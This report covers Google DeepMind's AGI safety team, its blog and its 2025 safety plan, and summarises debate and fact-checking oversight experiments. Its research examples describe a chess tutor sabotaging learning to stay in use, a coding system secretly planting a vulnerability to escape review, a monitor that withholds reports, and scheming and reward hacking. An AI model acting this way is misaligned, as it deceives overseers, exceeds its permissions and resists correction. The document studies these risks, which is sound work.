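# The DeepMind Safety Research blog after the Google DeepMind merger, 2023 to 2025

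## What the blog is, who writes it and what it published

DeepMind Safety Research is a blog on Medium where researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, explain their safety work to people outside the company. The writers come from the AGI Safety and Alignment team, which works on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

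Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. The standard method for language models is training on human feedback, in which people score or compare a model's answers and training adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and much of the blog is about what to do when they can't. Another part covers research on activations, the long lists of numbers a neural network computes while processing a text. Researchers try to work out from these what information the model has extracted from the text or what it is about to do.

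### From the first post to the merger

The blog is older than the team in its present form. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who posts as Vika, announced it on 27 September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. The first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical safety into specification (stating correctly what a system should do), robustness (keeping it safe when conditions change or someone attacks it) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it once it runs). They expected later posts to broadly fit this scheme and their own views to change.

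On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the other large AI group in the company, to form Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep up in the AI race. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that pooling the staff and giving them Google's computing power would speed up progress. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind and now ran the merged unit, gave much the same reason in a note to employees, which Google DeepMind (2023) published that day. He promised to build AI "safely and responsibly", named a vice president of product, and announced a scientific board but no change to safety research.

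In February 2024, Google DeepMind set up an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment and chose Anca Dragan to lead it. Dragan, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had earlier worked at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, and she kept her Berkeley laboratory alongside the new job. The organisation took in existing safety teams and added new ones, including a group for AGI safety. It also worked on more immediate problems, such as stopping Gemini, Google's family of language models, from giving bad medical advice. Dragan saw no conflict between this work and AGI safety, because she thought the technical solutions often overlap. She said she did not yet know how to be confident that a model won't misbehave in cases too rare for testers to find but common enough to turn up in use.

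### The team in its own words

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) gives the best description of the group in this period. The AGI Safety and Alignment team had by then grown out of two older teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, and it had two parts. AGI Alignment researched topics such as interpretability and oversight. Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous capabilities and maintained the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for handling severe risks from its most capable models. Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as executive sponsor. Dragan's wider organisation also included Gemini Safety, which handles safety training for current Gemini models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which works on how a model should deal with people whose values differ.

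The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in the first part of 2024. When a reader asked for the headcount, Shah answered that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one draws the boundary. The two growth rates compound to about 90%, so the team had nearly doubled in about twenty months, from a starting size of perhaps 16 to 26. A team of 30 to 50 is small for the job, though Shah's count leaves out Google DeepMind staff who work on present-day safety.

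For the previous year and a half the team had placed three large bets:

- Amplified oversight means using AI to help people judge AI outputs that they could not judge well alone. The aim is a sound training signal even for systems that know more than their overseers.
- Frontier safety asks whether a model is capable of catastrophic harm in the first place. Up to then the team had looked mostly at misuse, where a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, and it was starting on misalignment, where the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
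- Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The team hoped it would serve both of the other bets.

Shah and colleagues conceded that these bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". They wrote that even perfect amplified oversight might not be enough, because a system could behave well in training and then act in ways its overseers would reject in unfamiliar situations. They were therefore rewriting their whole approach, which resulted in the 145-page technical paper of April 2025. Fortune (2025) covered the paper mainly for the warning in it that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

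The overview is more useful than a list of achievements because it also plainly describes work that disappointed. One example is a study of grokking, a puzzling phenomenon in which a network that has long since mastered its training examples suddenly does well on new ones after much more training. The team explained this as a shift from memorisation to a general solution that gets the same result with smaller weights, which training favours. They were pleased with the science, since the theory had correctly predicted several new phenomena. But their hope that understanding training in this way would make AI safer had "mostly not panned out", and they stopped investing in the area.

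Tracr fared worse. It is a compiler that turns a small program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Since researchers know exactly what such a model computes, they can use it to test whether interpretability tools recover the known answer. Few people used it. Compiled models turned out to be too unlike trained ones, a risk the team had seen from the start and had hoped would matter less. An attempt to work out, neuron by neuron, how models recall facts also missed its main goal, though it ruled out some simple hypotheses. Another paper aimed to show that language models contain so many different features that look like "truth" that nobody could list them and pick out the model's real beliefs. The researchers judged that they "didn't quite hit that goal", probably because their model was too weak, but they did find features that misled several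 methods for extracting a model's knowledge.

One reader of the forum version argued that the team should centre on safety training and red teaming, which means attacking one's own models to find their weak points. The reader said that such work produces results that can be checked on real systems today, and that a company with full access to its models and plenty of computing power is far better placed to do it than a university. Shah replied that Google DeepMind does a lot of this work, mostly in other teams, and seldom publishes it because the effort is in applying known techniques. Shah also disagreed with making it the team's focus, because most of what it takes to make current products safe has little to do with misalignment in much more capable systems. Shah guessed that working only on current products would slow research on that misalignment by around a factor of ten. Shah thought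 some of the work was worth doing, for the practice and because real systems reveal problems that nobody thinks of in advance, but that it should not be the main activity "at least while models are still not that capable".

Two years later, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team had changed course. It had previously avoided current priorities for Gemini because they took up effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. Now it had a research area called Deep Alignment that works with the Gemini teams to get its methods into production. Shah and Farquhar reason that today's models probably resemble the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress on aligning today's models should carry over to the later ones. They add that if timelines are short, near-future Gemini models may do that research themselves. The change moved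 the team toward the reader's view, for a reason that fits the last condition in Shah's reply.

### The posts, and where else they appeared

The team's posts on Medium between October 2024 and November 2025 included the following.

- 18 October 2024: the overview by Shah, Farquhar and Dragan.
- December 2024: Bridgers, Jain and colleagues on amplified oversight, and on how AI assistance can help human raters, the people who score a model's outputs, to check facts.
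- January 2025: MONA, a training method meant to remove the incentive for reward hacking (getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want) where the hack takes several steps to carry out.
- February 2025: a free short course on AGI safety, with 75 minutes of talks and exercises.
- March 2025: disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and the decision to give them less priority.
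- July 2025: ways of testing and monitoring models for scheming, in which an AI system deliberately works around the safety measures that people have put in place.
- November 2025: consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a request in the same way when someone wraps it in flattery or in a trick meant to get past its safeguards.

Work from the eighteen months between the merger and the first of these posts came out as papers, evaluations of Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, and a set of short interpretability notes published in April 2024. The overview gathers most of it.

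DeepMind's safety researchers have always used other outlets besides Medium, and often published in those first. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion that shares posts and readers with LessWrong, carried the overview by Shah and colleagues on 20 August 2024, two months before Medium did. The Medium version is nearly identical apart from a new opening. Other posts are shortened versions of a longer paper or forum post. Sometimes the full text is on Medium and the forum has only a link and a few lines, as with the first post in 2018. The forum is usually the better place to find other researchers' reactions to a piece of work, and both the question about headcount and the complaint about red teaming come from its comments. The texts can also change after publication. For example, the forum version of the post by Bridgers and colleagues now directs readers to a paper that appeared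 ten months later.

In 2026 the team added a Substack newsletter. It was still "new" in July of that year, when the team cross-posted its latest overview from there to the forum. The newsletter's archive also includes the 2024 overview, dated October 2024, the month of the Medium version, so the archive dates don't show when the newsletter started. Substack seems to have replaced Medium for major updates. It is less clear whether the team has abandoned the older blog altogether, since Shah and Farquhar do not mention Medium.

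### How far to trust a laboratory's own blog

Google employs the people who write the blog, and many of their claims concern Google's own models. This matters less when the team reports that a tool it built found few users, or that a line of research did not help safety, because it has little to gain from saying so and critics who expected the failure could cite it. The same is true when the team has released the models or tools behind a result, because outsiders can rerun the work. It matters more when Shah and colleagues write that their tests of Gemini 1.5 were enough "to rule out extreme risk with high confidence", a judgement outsiders could not fully check, or that they set the standard for transparency about such tests, which is an assessment of their own work.

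Research that never appears is a harder problem. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it more difficult for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and often a need to convince several staff members that a paper should be published. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, the Google research on which modern language models are based. The company responded that it remained committed to research and that the new rules preserved its teams' ability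 to publish, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*.

The embargo reportedly targets commercially valuable research, so safety work may often fall outside it. The post on sparse autoencoders, published the month before the report, was very negative, but it criticized a method that many laboratories were using. An equally blunt post about a weakness in Gemini would be a much better test of how free the team is to publish criticism. Researchers seem to care about the publication rules. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the data firm Zeki showing that Google DeepMind was now gaining about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly twelve. Zeki linked the decline to the tighter publication policy, but its only evidence was that the two coincided.

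Many staff at the London laboratory also had to sign non-disparagement terms that bar them from criticising the company to get their jobs, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some were openly critical. It is uncertain whether Google would ever enforce the clause, or legally could, but one anonymous employee thought this did not matter because the purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause gives an employee who thinks a safety post too rosy a reason to keep quiet in public, though none of this is evidence that anyone altered a post.

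Much of what is missing is work the team has not published. Shah and Farquhar write that this includes most of its work on mitigations for severe risks and most of its recent work on amplified oversight, which consisted of experiments with debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Nobody outside the company can tell from the lack of published results whether those experiments are going well or badly.

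## Plans and arguments in the short course and the technical AGI safety paper

In early 2025 the team explained its reasoning in a short course for newcomers and then in a long technical paper. Neither reports a new experiment, so their value depends on whether their arguments are sound.

### The short course

The course is for students, researchers and professionals. It consists of recorded talks of four to ten minutes each, with a slide deck and an exercise workbook. The first part deals with the alignment problem, the second with the team's technical approach, and the third with governance, including the tests companies run for dangerous capabilities.

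The case for concern starts from instrumental subgoals, such as having resources or staying switched on, which help with almost any goal. A capable system that plans towards a goal its developers never wanted would have reason to pursue these subgoals too, and to resist people who get in the way. It could acquire such a goal through specification gaming, where the developers reward the wrong thing and the system does what they rewarded. It could also acquire one through goal misgeneralization, where the rewards are fine but more than one goal would have earned them in training, and the system learns one that leads to bad behaviour in new situations.

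One reader answered the exercise on instrumental subgoals with the example of a chess tutor. Its job is to bring a student up to a rating of about 2000 by adjusting the difficulty, but its actual goal is to play as many turns of chess as possible. It gets no more turns if the student quits, so staying in use becomes a subgoal. The tutor drags out games with cautious play and makes confusing moves that slow the student's learning, while allowing just enough progress to keep the student from giving up. The reader added that the tutor might never plan any of this, since training by trial and error could produce the same behavior.

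The course's other exercise is a quiz on classifying alignment failures. The tutor shows why this can be hard, because two different failures could produce the same behaviour. If the developers rewarded the number of turns as a stand-in for the student's interest, the failure is specification gaming, and they need a better reward. If they rewarded improvement, and the students who played most in training also improved most, the failure is goal misgeneralization, so the reward was right but they need more varied training.

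### Scope and assumptions of the paper

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) address only severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. They leave society to decide where the line falls between a fatal self-driving car crash, which doesn't count, and human extinction, which does. For most risks they favour releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. With severe harm, waiting for the first case would be unacceptable, so developers have to prepare on thin evidence, and some of their preparations may turn out useless. As a compromise, they work on dangers that could follow from foreseeable capabilities and postpone the rest.

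Shah and colleagues use "Exceptional AGI" as their reference point, meaning a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They postpone addressing the new risks that would come with superintelligence far beyond that level, as well as goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it reasons and learns after training.

The plan depends on five assumptions, which Samuel Albanie, a core contributor to the paper, discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025). One is that the most capable AI will keep coming from the current paradigm, in which developers apply more computing power, more data and better algorithms to learning and search. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis which found that this growth could continue to 2030, when the largest run could use 10,000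 times as much computing power as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They therefore concentrate on safety methods that fit into current training. If progress within the paradigm stalls, these methods would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. If a different paradigm takes over, they would have to rethink the whole approach.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI won't stop at human level. In chess, the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, which gives the program an expected win rate of 98.8%. They looked for a principled reason why other abilities should level off at the human maximum and found none. People will therefore need help from AI to supervise AI.

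*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* claims only that powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. Surveys of AI researchers have put the date for a 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task at 2061 (in 2016), 2060 (in 2022) and 2047 (in 2023), so these forecasts aren't stable enough to plan around. The team wants "anytime" measures that a developer could put in place at short notice.

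The next assumption is that AI could accelerate its own development, and here Shah and colleagues use a growth model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into it:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, λ measures how well extra effort pays, and θ is a constant. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, then I = cA, and the equation becomes:

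dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

When λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth is faster than exponential. The best data on λ/β come from computer chess, where the estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, a little more than one standard error below the critical value of 1. In other areas of software, with poorer data, the median estimate is above 1, though not significantly. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it overestimate growth, and future growth in hardware, which makes it underestimate growth. This evidence is enough to make planning for runaway growth sensible, though it doesn't show that such growth is likely. During runaway growth, researchers would have little time to react, and AI would have to do much of the safety work.

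### What happens if progress jumps

The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that general capabilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. Progress can still be very fast in calendar time if these inputs grow very fast. The assumption also allows for rare surprises in narrow skills, as long as no model goes from incapable to reliable in a single step. It makes the other assumptions manageable because the team can test its methods on each generation of models and prepare only for the next few.

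The evidence is good but imprecise. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points, which is large if the score is meant to warn of a dangerous ability. Another predicted the average score on 17 tasks to within one point. Shah and colleagues found only a few individual tasks on which a model went from guessing to above 90%, and in the two cases they name, the newer model had used roughly ten times the computing power or more. Some researchers argue that such jumps disappear under smoother measures. Shah and colleagues agree only in part, because users care whether the answer is right, and people tend to find the smooth measure after the jump has happened.

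"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" says that if AI went from chatbots to replacing all human economic activity in a single step, there would likely be "some major problem that we failed to foresee". In that case, postponing work on the risks of superintelligence would no longer be justified, and tests on one generation of AI would reveal little about the next.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, praises the team for publishing its reasoning but finds this assumption frightening. Mowshowitz considers the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fairly discontinuous, at least from the outside, and expects bigger ones. Even smooth gains in ability could change behaviour abruptly once a new strategy starts to work. A reply from the paper's side was that those steps fall well within its definition of continuity, and that a release can look like a leap to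 users when the developers saw steady progress. This answers the point about the GPT models, but Mowshowitz also asks for a plan in case a DeepMind experiment does produce an enormous jump, including who may stop the work and what happens next. The reply does not answer that request, and a company can need such a plan even if it thinks the jump unlikely.

Continuity also helps less if safety research falls behind. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, interviewed Shah about this on 4 December 2025. Shah, speaking personally and not for Google, thought that most alignment research resembles capabilities research so closely that the same AI labour could speed up both. Mowshowitz takes this use of AI to be the core of the plan, with future AIs doing the "alignment homework" that people once regarded as the last thing to hand over. Posting as rohinmshah, Shah disputes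 that description and compares using AI for research to hiring. A manager who hires talented people still has a plan, he argues, but has to watch for work that looks good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it. Critics worry about that same risk. The comparison fits the near term, but Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking on safety, and by then Mowshowitz's description would be close to accurate.

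### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who or what is at fault, because that largely determines the remedy.

- Misuse: a hacker might use the system to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company's announcement of the paper, give the example of an assistant that has to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already have.
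- Mistakes: the system causes harm without realising it. An AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them could have prevented it by behaving differently. An example is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of society to AI without any system seizing it.

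A misaligned system causes harm knowingly, in the broad sense that it could in principle have predicted the cause of the harm, even if it cannot put this knowledge into words and researchers can only detect it in the activations. Flattering a user by agreeing with their opinion is therefore misalignment, but a joke about death that hurts someone at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral.

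Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival laboratory Anthropic, found it odd for a company to write about its own product this way. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Clark imagines Ford listing "car as an adversary" among the long-term issues with its vehicles.

The paper doesn't discuss mistakes further because ordinary engineering works well when there is no adversary. Testing and gradual release have made severe harm from human mistakes very rare, and Shah and colleagues expect the same for AI. The paper also leaves out structural risks because each one needs its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which a single developer can't create. Mowshowitz accepts this division of labour but thinks that gradual disempowerment could end in extinction even if every AI system did what its user asked. If he is right, preventing misuse and misalignment would still leave a danger as large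 as the ones the plan addresses.

### Misuse and the Frontier Safety Framework

The strategy against misuse is to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, and it begins by checking whether a model has any. Researchers work out how an attacker could cause severe harm, build tests for the abilities the attacker would need, and decide in advance what score would be worrying. A model that scores lower needs no special protection.

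The developer trains a model above the threshold to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use and restricts its riskiest abilities to vetted customers. The developer also has to guard the model's weights, since a thief could undo many safeguards with a little extra training. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be better, but researchers had not found a dependable way to do it. Finally, a red team tries to break the defences, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work to make up for the greater effort real attackers might put in. The test measures how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues say translating the result into an overall level of risk needs more research.

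Google applies the strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework. According to Shah and Farquhar, the second version explained much more clearly which protections apply at each level of capability. It also added a section on misalignment, which they say no other company's framework had at the time. The nonprofits Apollo and Redwood Research advised on that section. Version 3 added harmful manipulation as a risk, and version 3.1 added a tier of less severe risks with lighter obligations.

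Critics called the first version weak and complained that it did not contain the word "commit". Shah told 80,000 Hours that leaving the word out made the document more honest. Anthropic's first policy of this kind contained many commitments, many of which the company later softened. Shah thinks a company can always back out of a promise made in a blog post, and that sometimes it should. A few years ago, many researchers wanted to add more writing about alignment to the training data so that models could help with alignment research. The prevailing opinion now is that such writing should be filtered out, because it may teach models how a malicious AI behaves and which safeguards to expect.

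This is a good defence of the Framework's accuracy. But a document with few commitments gives outsiders little to hold Google to, and those who don't already trust the company need something else. Shah recommended outside auditors with real access and time to learn the details, but was unsure whether the politics at the time allowed it. Detailed public scorecards would be the fallback.

Shah also defends relying on earlier tests of dangerous capabilities when a new model comes out. The Framework's thresholds leave a safety margin, so a test from a month earlier, or on the previous model, can be enough. This is safe only if the new model is not far more capable than the one tested, so the Framework also depends on continuity. Shah makes an exception for a model's inclination to do harm, because small changes in training can alter it sharply. Shah thinks developers need to test for that inclination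 before release if their argument for safety relies on it.

### Misalignment and the four safety cases

One scenario in the paper shows how misalignment could become severe. Developers reward a coding system for how many of its code changes are deployed, and it learns to pursue that number as its goal. At first it mostly writes good code, but takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. As the developers gain confidence in the system, they give it more permissions and supervise it less. It then secretly adds a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review, and from then on its goal conflicts with the interests of its overseers.

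The first line of defence is to train a model that has the right goal. Developers need amplified oversight to recognise bad behaviour that people would miss, and they also have to find and train on unusual situations in which the model is likely to go wrong. The second line is security and monitoring around the model, which should prevent severe harm even if the training has failed.

Mowshowitz doubts the first line of defense most. It aims for oversight as good as that of a person who understood all the reasons behind an output and had unlimited time to think about it. Mowshowitz sees no way to get near this with systems that work largely by correlations nobody can write down, but does suggest having people who can't program judge code with the help of AI. They would be in the same position as experts judging superhuman work, so researchers could try this without waiting for superhuman AI.

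A developer also has to show that the defences are good enough. Shah and colleagues propose doing this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. They describe four types of safety case for misalignment.

In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Capability tests can establish this. Shah and colleagues thought this kind of case suited the models of April 2025, but warned that it might not apply for much longer. In a supervision case, the developer argues that a person or system would notice a harmful output and prevent the damage. This argument fails if the monitor is itself a misaligned AI that chooses not to report what it sees.

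An incentives case is the argument that the model should have the right goal because its developer rewarded the right behaviour in training. The obvious problem is goal misgeneralization, since nobody knows how to show that training covered enough of the situations the model will meet. An understanding case would require researchers to analyse the finished model well enough to certify, without trying every input, that it produces only safe outputs. Shah and colleagues write that the field is far from being able to do this.

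Mowshowitz would accept only the inability safety case for now and calls the incentives case close to wishful thinking. He thinks supervision could work if the supervisor were far more capable than the model, but the developer would then need a safety case for the supervisor. Most of these objections are also in the paper, in milder words. The two sides differ mainly on whether further research will fix the problems. They agree that inability was the safety case best suited to the models of 2025 and that progress in AI would soon invalidate it.

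### What the plan cannot settle

Shah and colleagues call their technical plan only half of the picture and say that governance is at least as important. If one developer protects its models and another does not, an attacker will use the unprotected models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah later suggested that governance might be the harder problem in a period of rapid progress. AI that speeds up technical work may be much less useful to governments, or governments may be unwilling to use it. Wiblin pointed out that several groups were already planning to use AI for governance work, and Shah agreed but considered them a small part of the whole.

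The paper is a research agenda with many open problems, and it favours methods a developer could use soon. Shah and colleagues leave out slower research, such as formal proofs of safety, though they think it is worth funding. Mowshowitz objects that if every laboratory does the same, the slower work may never happen, because universities lack the speed and resources to take it over.

One commenter on Mowshowitz's critique suspected that Google would ignore or amend the plan when it became expensive. Shah's account of how the company makes decisions gives this worry some support. The safety team advises, but if Sundar Pichai disagrees, his decision stands. Shah does not think of the company as an opponent, and points out that DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team for many years without having to. But Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and any change can interfere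 with several of them, so the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. This may limit a plan with so many parts more than any shortage of ideas does.

### The turn to current models

In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar still recommended the paper as the best account of the team's overall vision, although the team had by then turned to aligning current Gemini models. That shift relies on continuity, because it assumes that lessons from today's models will apply to later ones. Shah and Farquhar also think that choices made now may be hard to reverse and could shape the alignment of future systems.

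The work listed so far concerns post-training, which turns a model trained on a large amount of text into a usable assistant. One study traces Gemini's safety properties to supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of good answers. Another examines why simple ways of filtering those examples fail to improve safety. In a third, researchers try to instil good traits with specially written documents.

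Seven months earlier, Shah had told 80,000 Hours that success in aligning current systems was not much evidence about the problems that first caused concern, such as supervising a system whose arguments people struggle to follow. The two positions are compatible if they concern different systems. A model that greatly speeds up AI research may still be similar to today's models, and lessons from Gemini could well apply to it. The team still needs amplified oversight to succeed for models whose work people can no longer judge.

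## Experiments on overseeing AI and on training it

If raters can't tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one, a model trained on their feedback may learn that convincing mistakes are rewarded as much as correct answers. Amplified oversight is meant to solve this problem by having AI help people judge such outputs. Shah and colleagues avoid the common name "scalable oversight" because it can also mean checking a very large number of outputs, which is a separate problem.

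### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue before a less capable judge. The method relies on the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth, because the opponent can point to the step where a lie fails and the judge only has to check that step. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

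Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how far this holds for real large language models (LLMs). The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, through GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study used nine tasks with 128 two-choice questions each and took about five million model calls. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. The other six hid nothing from the judge and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, so a weak judge's only disadvantage was a lack of skill or knowledge.

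Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. This was a low bar, since the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time and nobody opposed it. The comparison with a judge working alone was less flattering, and Shah and colleagues took three disappointing findings from the study:

- Debate helped most judges when they couldn't see the article, but they did significantly better when they simply got to read it. Theory suggested that debate should come close to this.
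- Where nothing was hidden, weak judges gained little or nothing. On the text tasks GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B did better without one.
- Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate. Debate needs a larger effect in the long run, because the debaters will keep improving and human judges mostly won't.

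Kenton and colleagues got a more encouraging result when the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions without an article, that answer was correct 84% of the time. When the model chose wrongly and had no opponent, it usually convinced the judge. With an opponent, judges caught the error much more often, although they also rejected some correct answers. This matters for training because a judge who approves a model's mistakes reinforces them.

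Shah and colleagues thought the arguments were quite good and the problem was the judges, since models get a lot of practice at answering questions and little at judging debates. They planned to train the judges first and then the debaters. The 2024 study involved no training and no human judges, so it is weak evidence about debate as a training method. Its models are also now old.

The theory also has a gap, because real debaters aren't perfect. An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the bad step. Suppose a large number x is the product of two primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The dishonest debater splits this into a thousand smaller claims, each that no number in a certain range divides x. Exactly one is false, but finding it means finding a factor of x, which can be infeasible. The honest debater doesn't know which claim to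 attack, even though a quick test would show that x isn't prime. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a way around this problem. The second debater gives a probability for each claim instead of having to pick one, and the first debater must then say which probability is unreasonable. In the example, the second debater could give every claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Over a thousand claims, that adds up to one expected error, which is enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. A dishonest debater who doesn't know where the false claim is can't show that any single estimate is off. The paper supports this with a mathematical proof, but language models may not behave like the debaters in the proof.

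The team later ran debate experiments that Shah and Farquhar say are unpublished. The results may show whether training the judges and debaters fixed the problems from 2024.

### Combining human and AI raters

The December 2024 post by Bridgers and colleagues proposes two ways for people and AI to produce better ratings together. In rater assistance, a person rates with an AI tool that points out flaws or does part of the checking. In hybridization, people and AI rate separately, and the developer uses whichever rating is more likely to be right for each item. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues published the data on 30 October 2025 in *Human-AI Complementarity*, which they later revised.

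The task was to decide whether a sentence from one of Gemini's answers was accurate. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. The raters in the experiments came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, and most had no special fact-checking skills.

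The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

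The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the human vote, which is still below the AI.) But there were 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and on these it scored only 60.5%, against 71.3% for people. Sending just those sentences to people therefore adds

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

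and brings the total to 89.3%. The gain is small because people rate only 15% of the sentences and aren't very good at those either. It may also be slightly too high, since the team chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the result.

When the raters also saw the AI's search results and selected quotes, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

### Over-reliance and practice

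Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups and showed each group a different part of the AI's output to find out which kind of help works. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help. Search results and quotes raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters over-rely on the AI, trusting it when they shouldn't have. Raters who saw all of this scored 86% when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the AI was wrong, they scored significantly below the 61.5% that unassisted raters got. The AI was wrong on about four in ten of these sentences, so most of the benefit disappeared. Hybridization makes this problem worse because it gives people the cases where the AI's reasoning is least reliable.

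Showing raters quotes without the AI's verdict improved their accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. A quote can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who see no verdict have to reach their own. A verdict alone caused no significant over-reliance, but a verdict with a confidence score did, even though a score of 62% or less should have made people careful. The raters had also read several warnings that the AI could be wrong. In a further test, offering to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right didn't reduce over-reliance either.

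One group of raters saw a simple form of debate, made up of one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it either, and scored 64.9%. This was a poor test of debate, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and the raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest form of help. Some may have ignored it.

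When the team later went back to the same pool of raters, quotes no longer made a significant difference. The raters had more practice by then, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Presumably the practised raters could find good evidence themselves, so they had less to gain from the AI's help and could still be misled by it.

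This also makes the 91.3% harder to interpret, because that experiment was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. When practised raters later worked without help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 90.5% with quotes. Much of the apparent gain from quotes may therefore be due to practice. The ten-group comparison is better evidence, and it supports Shah and Farquhar's statement that AI-generated evidence "helps a lot", but only for less practised raters.

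### The case for keeping people involved

Jain and colleagues think human raters will still be needed even if AI raters keep improving. People and AI have different weaknesses, so a model that learns to fool one may not fool the other. An AI rater might also deliberately sabotage the ratings, and society has far more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI. Finally, they argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences.

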